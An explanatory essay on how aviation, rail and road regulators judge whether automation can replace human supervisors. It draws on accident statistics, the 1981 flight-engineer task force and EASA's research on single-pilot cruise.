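# How regulators decide whether automated transport and industrial systems may run with fewer human supervisors

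## What the human supervisor is for, and how permission to remove one is given

Airliners, trains, nuclear reactors and road vehicles are subject to minimum staffing rules, which require a set number of qualified people to be present or on duty. Autopilots, automatic train control and computerised plant controls now do much of what those people once did by hand. A large part of the remaining work is human oversight, which means watching an automated system with the ability and authority to correct or stop it. Manufacturers and operators ask regulators for permission to run with fewer supervisors, or none, and the crews' unions usually object. The regulator then has to judge whether the new arrangement is safe enough. A common test is whether it provides an equivalent level of safety, meaning that it is at least as safe as the arrangement it replaces. There is nearly always little evidence,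 because serious accidents are rare. Companies that deploy AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human approval, now face a similar question.

### The jobs of a second person

Part of the job is work that nobody has automated. According to the US Department of Transportation, the second member of an American freight crew, usually the conductor, sets hand brakes, throws track switches that have no remote control and obtains authority to occupy a stretch of track. Lists of such duties tend to look miscellaneous because they cover what automation has left over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, with little thought for whether the rest makes a sensible job.

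Two people at the controls can also check each other, because if both read the instrument or signal, one can catch the other's mistake before it has consequences. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA, 2025) describes two pilots as two layers of protection. That is fair as long as they make mistakes independently, but two tired pilots who trust the same faulty display can make the same mistake, which makes them closer to one layer.

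A human supervisor also takes over when the machine or a colleague fails. *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a study of single-pilot operations, cites American accident data on pilot incapacitation from 1980 to 1989. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all of the deaths in single-pilot operations. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. These figures show that a second pilot can take over from an incapacitated one, but they can't be used to work out death rates, because they come without flight hours and the two kinds of flying differ in much besides crew size.

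On a train, a device can do some of this work. An alerter sounds alarms when the locomotive engineer (the driver) has not moved the controls for a set time, and brakes the train to a stop if nobody responds. A stopped train is usually safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Bainbridge made the same distinction, recommending automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and expecting trouble where someone has to stabilise the process instead.

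Some emergencies require work away from the controls that even perfect driving software would not do. In *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) said the second crewmember's tasks include responding to a derailment or a leak of hazardous cargo, and clearing a road crossing when emergency crews need to get through.

A human supervisor can also be held responsible for what happens. The European certification standard for large aeroplanes lists command decision-making among the crew's functions, next to navigation and collision avoidance. A captain holds a licence that an authority can take away, and gives orders that an investigator can question afterwards. Bainbridge expected people to stay in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human in them.

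### Why a watcher may protect nobody

Automation leaves people with two tasks, in Bainbridge's account, monitoring the machine and taking over from it, and it makes them worse at both.

She cited vigilance experiments going back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators do not keep checking equipment that has worked reliably for a long time. Compulsory logs help little, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. When a computer handles more variables than a human can, and does it faster, even an alert person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

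The manual skill needed to take over decays with disuse, especially the feel for how much to correct and when. A veteran who has spent years watching may therefore handle the plant like a novice, overshooting and then having to correct the overshoot. Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour early to build one up. Yet a takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than an ordinary shift. She also worried about the next generation of supervisors, who, unlike the first, will never have run the plant by hand.

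Bainbridge did not conclude that the operator should be removed. She proposed that operators take some hands-on control in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible, and she thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training. In a later review, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch judged that Bainbridge's concerns had since shown up in incidents and accidents.

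A supervisor's presence on the roster is therefore weak evidence of protection. In a footnote to its crew-size rule, the FRA argued that a runaway train does not disprove the need for a second crewmember, even if that crewmember set too few hand brakes, since poor rules or training may be to blame and a lone engineer would have had even fewer options. That is a reasonable reply about one accident, but over many accidents a safeguard that often fails is worth less than one that seldom does, whatever the cause.

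A human supervisor's value to safety is the harm the person prevents that the automation would miss, minus the harm the person causes. Suppose a railway's automation misses 20 dangerous faults a year, and an attendant catches 12 of them in time to prevent an accident but causes 5 accidents by mistake. Keeping the attendant prevents a net 7 accidents a year. If long, quiet shifts cut the catches to 4, the attendant causes one more accident than he prevents, and the railway would be safer without one. Better automation also reduces the attendant's value, because it leaves fewer faults to catch. Real regulators rarely know any of these numbers, partly because collisions are recorded but a mistake that a colleague caught in time may not be.

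### Routes to permission

The legal route determines which side must supply the missing numbers. Lawyers call this the burden of proof, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

The broadest route is to change the rule for everyone. Under *14 CFR Part 11*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally publishes a proposal before it issues a final rule, with shortcuts for emergencies and for changes that it expects nobody to oppose. Outsiders can also petition for a change. The FAA screens petitions for urgency and priority and promptly denies those that do not qualify, according to the Federal Register's *General Rulemaking Procedures* (2000). In practice, whoever wants to change the current law has to justify the change. This is the operator if the law already requires a second person, or the side that wants a second person if the law does not address the question.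 The Federal Railroad Administration therefore had to defend a two-person rule for trains, while conceding that it lacked the data to estimate the benefits in dollars.

A waiver or exemption lets a named party depart from a rule without changing the rule, usually with conditions. According to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ*, the applicant has to explain why an exemption would benefit the public, and why it would either not harm safety or provide at least the level of safety that the rule provides. *Federal Railroad Administration's Procedures for Waivers and Safety-Related Proceedings* (2024) explains that a railroad waiver must be "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety", and that the petitioner has to justify it. Railroad waivers generally expire, and renewal is never automatic. "Consistent with" is a loose phrase. In October 2024 the FRA proposed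 to define it as at least as safe as the status quo, but it dropped the proposal at the end of December with the notice *Procedures for Waivers and Safety-related Proceedings; Withdrawal* (2024), which left its safety board without a written definition. A regulator can also limit how much damage a mistaken exemption could do. The research institute RAND described a cap on American vehicle-safety exemptions of 2,500 sales per exemption a year, at a time when the industry was seeking as many as 100,000.

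In type certification, the regulator judges the design of the machine, and the manufacturer carries the burden of proof. Rutten and colleagues explain that to certify a large aeroplane for one pilot in Europe, the manufacturer would have to show that one person can manage the flight path, navigation, communications, aircraft systems and command decisions in every phase of flight, and can reach the controls. Some small jets are already approved for one pilot. The Honda HA-420 may fly with a single pilot if the autopilot works and the quick-reference handbooks are on board, and its operators may not significantly alter the cockpit without fresh approval. Even when an aircraft is certified for one pilot, a separate operating rule can still require two, as the European one does for large aeroplanes. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, concluded that research could not sufficiently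 demonstrate equivalent safety with one pilot at the controls in cruise. Because the burden of proof lies with those who want fewer pilots, that conclusion was enough to hold the idea back without proof that it was dangerous.

Under staged approval, the regulator widens the permission as the applicant meets set conditions. A company might begin with a safety driver, a person in the vehicle who can take over during tests, then run empty vehicles, then carry passengers. The applicant has to prove only enough for the next stage, and each stage produces evidence for the one after. Other road users are exposed to any risk from the trial. A regulator can keep the burden of proof on the applicant after approval by adding a reversion condition, which restores the old level of human checking if a measured failure rate crosses a threshold.

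An operator under a general duty may need no specific permission to remove a supervisor. British employers owe duties to employees and third parties "so far as is reasonably practicable", a framework that also underlies rail safety regulations, as the trade publication SHP (2023) explains. The operator assesses the risk and decides for itself whether to go ahead. If it is later prosecuted, Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes it prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. UK Parliament's *Health and safety breaches proof* records an MP asking the government to put that onus on the prosecution instead. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants will already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty. The burden is heavy, but it gives little help to a union that wants to stop a change before it happens. The test differs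 as well, since an operator can satisfy it without showing that the new arrangement matches the old one.

### Counting accidents that hardly ever happen

Suppose that a vehicle has a probability r of a fatal accident in each mile. Its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the tester needs n to be so large that a vehicle with rate r would get through cleanly only 5% of the time:

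(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r. The same calculation applies to flight hours or reactor-years.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the rule of three to American roads, where people died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to roughly 435 million miles. Meeting either requirement would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 11 billion miles. The human death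 rate used for comparison also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles, including RAND's, rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crash counts are low. The objection does not affect the 275 million mile figure, which comes from the exact formula. It has little effect on the 11 billion mile figure, because a test of that length would include about 99 deaths, and Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only when there are more than 30. The objection matters more for real fleets, which have had few deaths or none.

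Measuring the rate of more common events takes far less driving. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the failure-free distance drops to 3.9 million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, could therefore compare injury crashes with human benchmarks after 7.14 million driverless miles. The cars' rate of 0.41 per million miles amounts to about three crashed vehicles. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.08 deaths over the same distance, so the absence of deaths would have been almost no evidence of safety. The method's weakness is that a low injury rate may not mean a low death rate, because a machine may avoid ordinary crashes and still fail badly in a rare situation that a person would have handled.

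Miles driven with a safety driver on board have another flaw as evidence for removing the driver, because the driver may have prevented some accidents. Applicants therefore also use simulation and scenario tests, and may present the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kalra and Paddock thought that some uncertainty would remain even after all of these methods were used. They recommended pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and requirements that change with the results, which is close to staged approval.

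### Approving too early and too late

A regulator that has to decide under that uncertainty will sometimes get it wrong. If it approves a system too early, passengers, crews and bystanders suffer injuries that the old arrangement would have prevented, and the bystanders never chose to take part. Waiting too long means that human error keeps killing people who would have survived under automation, and that operators and their customers keep paying for staff they don't need.

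A strict burden of proof leads to fewer premature approvals but more late ones. In one of Kalra and Paddock's examples, a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers has only an even chance of passing the test after 5 billion miles. They suspected that people would worry less about this error than about a premature approval. That seems right, if only because an inquiry can identify the people killed in a robotaxi crash but not those whom an earlier approval would have saved.

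Employers and unions both have a stake in money and safety. Smaller crews save railways wages, and freight interests told the FRA that the cost of its rule would push traffic from rail to road, in comments that the agency answered under the heading *New Technology and Automated Operations*. But a wreck can also leave a railway with damaged equipment, compensation to pay and perhaps no permission to run with a smaller crew. Unions lose members when posts are cut, but pilots are also on board when something goes wrong, and AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* mentions safety and job security together as the pilot unions' concerns. Bainbridge wrote that workers whose job has shrunk to monitoring may insist on high pay as the last sign of a status that the work no longer justifies. Workers also seem to value skill for its own sake. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to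 be present during the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

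## The removal of the flight engineer from American airliners, 1965 to 1981

For about three decades, large American airliners carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. The engineer sat behind the pilots, often at a panel on the side wall, and looked after the engines, fuel, electrical supply, hydraulics and cabin pressure while they flew. The job grew out of repair work. Pan American began carrying a mechanic in 1933 to make repairs in flight or at remote stations, according to the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), which ended the long dispute over the third crew member.

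### A rule based on weight

In May and June 1947, three accidents to four-engined DC-4s killed 145 people in just over two weeks, according to a chronology on the website aiREFORM. President Truman appointed a board of inquiry, and that October the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, held hearings on crew size. Pilots and flight engineers asked for a third crew member. Most manufacturers and airlines objected, except Lockheed, which had designed its Constellation for three, and Eastern and TWA, which had committed to buying it. In April 1948 the Board ordered airlines to carry a licensed flight engineer on any aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 80,000 lb.

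American Airlines had DC-6s, which Douglas had designed for two pilots. It asked the Board to conduct scientific studies and to suspend the rule for that type in the meantime. In *Additional Crew Complement Requirements* (Civil Aeronautics Board, 1948), the Board refused, with one member dissenting. It used weight as a stand-in for complexity, reasoning that the only three four-engined types in production above the rule's weight limit all required so much attention in the cockpit that two pilots might at times be unable to do everything. An engineer could take over mechanical chores while the pilots flew on instruments, and could deal with a fire without either pilot leaving his seat. The Board cited no measurements of workload, but it promised to change the rule if somebody produced a simpler aircraft of that size.

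Weight became a worse guide to how many crew an aircraft needed as designers automated more of its systems. McLucas and colleagues note that the first big jets, the Boeing 707 and the DC-8, needed three people in American airline service, while their military versions had no third position. A manufacturer could also get under a weight limit without simplifying the aircraft. A contributor to the pilots' forum thread *Boeing 737 Certification rules as a two crew aircraft* claims, without citing documents, that Douglas delivered the first DC-9s with a fuel tank deactivated to keep their weight down.

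In 1964 the Civil Aeronautics Board concluded that crew size should depend on the complexity of the operation and the workload it creates. The FAA, by then the safety regulator, adopted this standard in April 1965, but only for new designs. *14 C.F.R. § 121.387 Flight engineer* (1965) still required a flight engineer on heavy aircraft types certified before 2 January 1964. The 707 and DC-8 therefore carried flight engineers for as long as US airlines flew them.

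### Certification by workload

Under *§ 25.1523 Minimum flight crew* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), the manufacturer of a newer type has to show that its proposed crew is "sufficient for safe operation". The assessment covers each person's workload, how easily the crew can reach and work the controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft will do. *Appendix D to Part 25* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) names six functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It also lists factors that affect this workload, including the simplicity of the controls, the number and urgency of the procedures, the mental and physical effort of coping with a malfunction, and the possibility that one pilot becomes incapacitated.

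Appendix D sets no maximum workload, so the result depends heavily on who assesses the aircraft and what they compare it with. The manufacturer proposes the crew and produces most of the evidence, and FAA staff review the tests and fly on some of them. In 1980 the standard tool was time-line analysis, in which engineers list the actions that a flight requires and check that the crew has time for them, usually by comparison with an earlier design. This method measures physical activity but not stress or mental effort, as McLucas and colleagues acknowledged, so assessments of those relied on test pilots' opinions. The FAA had not written the planned chapter on crew size in its flight-test guide, and its evaluators worked from past practice and Appendix D. In its 1993 guidance to manufacturers, *AC 25.1523-1*, the FAA still called the methods of evaluating workload "far less straightforward"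 than checks on the controls.

Comparing a new aircraft with an earlier design also meant that nobody had to compare a crew of two with a crew of three. The FAA approved the first DC-9 for two pilots in 1965, and Douglas later compared the DC-9-80 with the DC-9-50, which also had a two-pilot crew. The pilots' union, ALPA, argued that the law let the FAA order any test it reasonably thought necessary, including a trial of both crew sizes. The FAA replied that it could only accept or reject the design the applicant had submitted.

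### Bargaining over the 737

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) had its own members' jobs to consider. Licensed mechanics had once held the third cockpit seat, according to Prentice (2001) in *So You Want To Be A Flight Engineer?*. In 1961 the National Mediation Board, a federal labour agency, decided a dispute at one airline in favour of the pilots who wanted that seat, and labour action followed at other airlines.

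When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 for a crew of two in 1967, ALPA contested the crew size airline by airline, through contracts and arbitration. It could point to a trial it had run with United, in which the third crew member noticed significantly more traffic and more missed procedures than either pilot did. McLucas and colleagues later gave the trial little weight because everyone on board had a stake in the outcome. But the arbitrators concluded that a third person would add to safety while the aircraft was new, even if two should eventually be enough. In 1970 they required United to use a three-person crew for the length of the next union contract, and Western, Wien and Frontier followed. Aloha won the right to fly with two in 1971 because it operated in good weather and light traffic.

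These rulings were consistent with the certificate, because the FAA had asked whether two people were sufficient and the arbitrators asked whether a third would help. But contracts can be renegotiated, and Frontier's pilots gave up the third seat in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike over it in 1977, and in 1979 an emergency board appointed by President Carter got them to accept a crew of two. By 1980 only United and Western still flew the 737 with three.

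### The DC-9-80 and the strike threat

Douglas applied to certify the DC-9-80 in August 1977. The main change for the pilots was a digital system that combined the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight guidance. The test programme took more than 1,000 flight hours, and the FAA took part in about 40% of them. It included a "mini-airline" trial, in which crews flew for three days in a row through busy airports, by day and by night, with duty hours close to the legal limit. The testers simulated equipment failures and an incapacitated pilot. Every evaluator concluded that two people could fly the aircraft safely, and the FAA certified it in August 1980.

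ALPA drew a different conclusion from the same trial. It found numerous errors in the crews' daily logs, although workload had never been high, and asked how many there would be on a bad day. It wanted tests with ordinary airline pilots, harsher scenarios, and full-mission simulation, in which a crew flies a complete flight in a simulator with realistic traffic and faults. The FAA answered that suitable simulators did not exist, and it allowed two-person crews without the tests ALPA wanted. An earlier regulator had likewise imposed a third crew member without the studies an airline had requested in 1948.

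The Douglas DC-9-80 alone would hardly have justified a national strike. But according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, Boeing was also planning two-person cockpits for its next two airliners, the 757 and 767, with a shared layout so that pilots could fly both on one rating. Airlines would pay one salary fewer on each flight for the life of the aircraft, and ALPA would lose the third cockpit seat throughout the next generation of airliners. The union sued over the DC-9-80 and threatened to strike on 2 March 1981. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, it called off the strike in an agreement that led to a presidential task force. President Reagan appointed the members on 5 March and gave them 120 days. In his memorandum, he did not mention the strike but explained that the FAA, which would ordinarily handle such questions, had neither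 an Administrator nor a deputy at the time.

### The task force's answer

Reagan chose three people from outside the airlines, the manufacturers and the unions. John McLucas, the chairman, ran a division of the satellite company Comsat and had been Secretary of the Air Force and head of the FAA, whose decision he was now reviewing. Fred Drinkwater ran aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and Howard Leaf, a lieutenant general, was Inspector General of the Air Force. Their technical staff came mostly from NASA and the military. They held ten days of public hearings, at which the parties could rebut each other's testimony but not question each other. They also rode in cockpits on dozens of flights, visited the manufacturers and tried the 767's systems in a simulator.

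McLucas and colleagues reported unanimously on 2 July, a day before the deadline. They found that the DC-9-80 was safe with a crew of two and had been properly certified, and that safety would not justify adding a third crew member. They concluded that the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 "potentially can be operated safely by a crew of two", subject to certification.

They sided mostly with the manufacturers on the simulator tests. They encouraged more simulation but rejected ALPA's proposal to test every new type with both crew sizes, arguing that differences in training, procedures and personality would mask any effect of crew size. This objection was fair, but it also meant that no practical experiment could show that crew size made no difference, so the decision had to rest on pilots' judgement and the accident record.

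### What the accident record could show

Both sides cited accident statistics. The FAA had found a significantly lower accident rate with two-person crews after excluding accidents it considered unrelated to the crew. When McLucas and colleagues applied the FAA's own criteria, they excluded 50 more accidents, and the two-person rate was slightly but not significantly higher. Boeing claimed that two-person jets were safer worldwide. ALPA objected that Boeing's three-person group included wide-body aircraft with high accident rates, but ALPA's own analysis included older turboprops in the two-person group.

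The task force therefore started again with 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
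| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large gap in the first row is mostly due to people injured in turbulence on Boeing 747s, so it is weak evidence about cockpit crews. Three-person crews do better in the last row, but two-person aircraft flew shorter routes. The rates imply that their average flight lasted about 55 minutes, compared with nearly two hours for the others. Since most accidents happen near airports, an aircraft that takes off and lands more often will look worse per hour. The second row is therefore the fairest comparison, and the task force reported no significant difference there.

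It then concluded that aircraft with two-person crews were "at least as safe" as those with three, but there were too few accidents to support this. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. The true two-person rate per departure could plausibly have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to nearly 40% above it.

The groups also differed in more than crew size. The three-person group contained the oldest jets, the 707 and DC-8, as well as the largest. The two-person group consisted of the DC-9, the British BAC-111 and most 737s, all short-haul jets with two engines. McLucas and colleagues checked the number of engines, the airline, pilot experience and flight length, and found that none of them distorted the totals. They could not check for the effect of cockpit design, because nearly every aircraft flown by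 two people had been designed for two. The exception was the 737, which airlines flew with either two or three. But there were too few events to compare (in the records of rule violations, five with two-person crews and three with three-person crews), and the arbitrators had allowed Aloha two pilots precisely because its flying was easy.

Reports of smaller mishaps were more favourable to ALPA. In a voluntary reporting system run by NASA, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. In near-collisions that a three-person crew spotted in time to take evasive action, the third member saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, slightly more than an equal share. The task force set this evidence aside because nobody had verified the reports and many did not give the crew size. Three-person crews also reported more near-collisions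 per departure, which could mean they had more or noticed more.

ALPA also argued that a third person catches the pilots' mistakes. The task force countered by citing a National Transportation Safety Board study. In 12 approach and landing accidents with a three-person crew, the third member had warned the pilot of a deviation only twice. This is weak evidence because accident records leave out every approach on which a warning prevented an accident.

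The most useful evidence was probably the task force's review of individual accidents. In many of them, only the pilot at the controls would have had time to act, or the captain already had all the information another person could have given. Together with the record of 19 million departures by two-person jets, this made it unlikely that a third crew member offered a large safety benefit, though a small one remained possible. The law required the manufacturer to prove that two crew members were enough, but once the FAA had accepted that proof, the union in effect had to show that a third would make flying safer, which inconclusive statistics could not do.

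### After the decision

The task force attached no conditions to the DC-9-80's certificate, and so set none that would have brought back the third crew member. For future types, it recommended that the FAA hire software specialists, add airline pilots to its certification teams and finish the missing chapter of its test guide. It also wanted tests with combinations of broken equipment, because airlines may dispatch an aircraft with some equipment out of order, and pilots must take over the work of an automatic system that fails. It recommended relief crews for very long flights. Critics had asked for periodic recertification of crew size, but the task force thought the FAA's routine inspections would reveal any decline in safety.

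It also urged the FAA to give its highest priority to keeping aircraft apart. Nine days before the report, the agency had chosen TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and in its fuller version tells them to climb or descend. The FAA expected production to begin in three to four years. New aircraft would therefore fly without a third crew member to help watch for traffic before TCAS was available to do part of that work.

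Boeing had planned to certify the 767 with a crew of three in July 1982 and a crew of two in February 1983. But a forum contributor who writes from the designers' point of view recalls in *UAL Thinking???* that the company converted the aircraft already in assembly to two-person cockpits, except the first, which kept its third station through the flight tests. Airlines were flying the 767 with two pilots by September 1982 and the 757 by January 1983. In 1989 the 747-400, the largest airliner of its day, also flew without a flight engineer.

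American flying became much safer in the decades that followed, with two-pilot aircraft making up nearly all of the passenger fleet. Between the Colgan Air crash of February 2009 and the collision over Washington in January 2025, no accident on a scheduled American passenger airline killed more than one passenger. Little of this improvement can be credited to smaller crews, because over the same period airlines adopted TCAS, better ground-proximity warnings, more reliable engines and new training in how crews work together, and no similar fleet with three-person crews remained for comparison. The record does limit how much harm removing the flight engineer can have done, since a third crew member could only have prevented accidents that happened, and there were very few by the 2010s.

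ALPA lost the argument over the third seat, and The Christian Science Monitor called the decision a blow to the union. ALPA had called off its walkout in return for a public review of an FAA decision, and the review panel recommended several measures the union wanted, including airline pilots on certification teams, faster work on collision avoidance and better protection for pilots who report their own mistakes. The FAA could ignore these recommendations. The old weight rule kept a third seat on the older jets until airlines retired them, which softened the loss for people already in the job. Pilots in that seat could also hope to become copilots, but career flight engineers, who had a separate union and had argued alongside ALPA, generally had no copilot's seat to move to. ALPA now defends the two-pilot crew against proposals to reduce it to one pilot.

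## Single-pilot cruise in European airliners, 2021 to 2026

After airliners stopped carrying flight engineers, manufacturers began to ask whether both pilots need to be awake. Under their nearer-term proposal, extended minimum crew operations, both pilots would fly the take-off and landing, but one would be alone at the controls for long stretches of the cruise while the other slept. A more distant proposal, single-pilot operations, would have only one pilot on board. According to Vasile's *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research*, manufacturers took both ideas to EASA, which has studied them since 2021.

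European rules require two pilots at their stations on any commercial flight by a jet, or by an aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. EASA opened a rulemaking task to permit single-pilot cruise, provided that it was at least as safe as flying with two pilots. This condition put the burden of proof on those who wanted the change. EASA commissioned the research from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, and researchers from the German Aerospace Centre reported on the simulator trials.

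### What airlines would save

On the longest flights, airlines carry three or four pilots, who take turns to rest while two stay at the controls. If two pilots could cover the same flight by resting in turn, the airline would save one or two salaries per flight. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, describe a smaller long-haul crew as the aim of the proposal, but they expect airlines to pay for new equipment, procedures and training without saving any money. They assume that the European limits on flying and duty time, which require airlines to carry the extra pilots, will not change.

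The result depends on this assumption. The consortium had itself defined single-pilot cruise as a way to extend a two-pilot crew's flight time through rest on board, and the limits on flight time would presumably have to change before airlines could use it that way. Zon and Roelen acknowledged that longer duty periods might save money but did not estimate how much. Crews might also benefit, since one pilot could sleep while the other flew alone, but the researchers could not say whether pilots would end up less tired.

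Single-pilot cruise would extend an existing practice, since airlines already let one pilot nap during cruise. European guidance on this "controlled rest" allows up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover before the pilot resumes control. The proposed shift is 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and hear a briefing.

### The 1% rule

Aviation doctors commonly accept a pilot for two-pilot flying if the chance of a sudden incapacitation is no more than about 1% a year. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the hourly risk is about one in a million:

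0.01 / 8,760 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

The rule aims for something a thousand times rarer, one fatal accident from this cause per billion flight hours. The usual derivation gets there with two more factors:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The one-tenth figure is the share of the flight spent near the ground, where a slow handover is most likely to end in a crash. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) explain in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* that the rule is based on these phases. The one-hundredth figure is the assumed chance that the other pilot fails to take over in time.

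ALPA's *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) attributes the whole factor of 1,000 to the second pilot. The second pilot accounts for the factor of 10 as well as the factor of 100, because the calculation can leave out nine-tenths of the flight only if somebody can still land the aircraft. With one pilot on board and no automation able to land, every incapacitation ends in a crash, and the risk returns to one in a million per hour. Stricter medical examinations could not make up the difference, because they would have to lower the yearly risk of incapacitation to 0.001%, and Zon and Roelen note that periodic screening cannot predict more than half of all incapacitations.

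Single-pilot cruise sacrifices much less of the second pilot's protection than flying with one pilot throughout. Both pilots are at the controls near the ground, and the resting pilot, if woken, can still land the aircraft. To limit fatal accidents to one per billion hours flown with one pilot at the controls, the combination of alarm, autopilot and resting pilot could fail in at most one of every 1,000 cases in which the flying pilot is incapacitated.

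Heart attacks and strokes are also only a small part of what a colleague notices. For EASA's *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, the consortium surveyed European pilots online. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck report that about 4,160 of them gave information on incapacitation, and that they had noticed a subtle incapacitation in a colleague roughly twice in every 1,000 flight hours, about 2,000 times the rate in the medical rule. The two figures measure different things, because the survey did not define "subtle" and the answers probably include tiredness, the impairment pilots mentioned most. Still, a lone pilot is far more likely to doze off than to collapse, and the 1% rule does not cover dozing.

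### Going through the flight, scenario by scenario

Zon and Roelen started from a description of a normal crew's tasks, grouped into coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing the flight path and handling contingencies. For about 25 scenarios, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, they then asked what would change if one pilot were alone. Because they did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, the framework could show where protection was missing but not how many accidents the gaps would cause.

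In most scenarios where something goes wrong, the manufacturers plan for the lone pilot to end the colleague's rest period and call them back. But someone who has just woken suffers from sleep inertia, a grogginess that impairs thinking and can last up to 35 minutes, and also needs a briefing. Until the colleague is ready, the lone pilot has to deal with the fault as well as the flying, navigation and radio, and the workload is often highest in the first few minutes, when the colleague can help least.

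Some emergencies leave no time for the resting pilot to wake up fully. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. Zon and Roelen were unsure whether the resting pilot could wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. In a fire, the lone pilot would probably call for help at once, even if the resting pilot would still be groggy.

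The benchmark for an automatic monitor of pilot incapacitation is a second pilot. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice a subtle incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. Even so, the consortium found no instrument that could match a human across the whole range of symptoms. Eye trackers can measure how long the eyelids stay closed, but sunglasses and changing light may stop them from working. Software can look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time in cruise. A device that requires a response at intervals, like the alerter on a locomotive, might interrupt other work or raise false alarms. Cabin crew, whom some cargo flights don't carry, could check every 15 minutes, but an incapacitation might go unnoticed for nearly that long, and most crew would struggle to spot a pilot who was confused but awake.

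An aircraft system can cross-check predictable tasks, such as following the right steps after a known failure. It has much more difficulty checking a judgement about where to divert, or detecting that false satellite signals have shifted the displayed position while every reading looks plausible. In these cases a lone pilot would have to check their own work, and someone who has misread a situation once may well misread it again.

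A violent passenger might block the resting pilot's way back to the cockpit. The pilot flying alone must also stay strapped in because of the risk of sudden turbulence, so cannot go to the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, which is less than the 150-minute shift. If the need became urgent, which would happen far more often than an engine fire, Zon and Roelen would count the pilot flying as incapacitated, at a time when the other pilot might be barely awake.

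### Waking a pilot for an engine fire

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested how well a crew copes when one pilot has just woken up. They planned for ten crews to fly an Airbus A320 simulator twice, once with the pilot's rest interrupted and once without, but recruitment was difficult and five crews flew once each. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. From half past six, the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit with a blanket, a sleeping mask and electrodes on his face.

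After 67 minutes, air traffic control told three crews that their destination had closed, so each captain had to wake his colleague. Three minutes later an engine caught fire. The other two crews completed the 150 minutes without interruption and had the same engine fire 40 minutes afterwards.

| Average minutes from the fire warning | Rest interrupted (3 crews) | Rest completed (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
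| Fire button pushed | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 | 2.3 |

The urgent steps took about the same time either way. The last row differs largely because one crew needed 11 minutes to clear the warning, which is not an urgent step. In one of the three interrupted crews, though, the first officer did not think he was fit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could.

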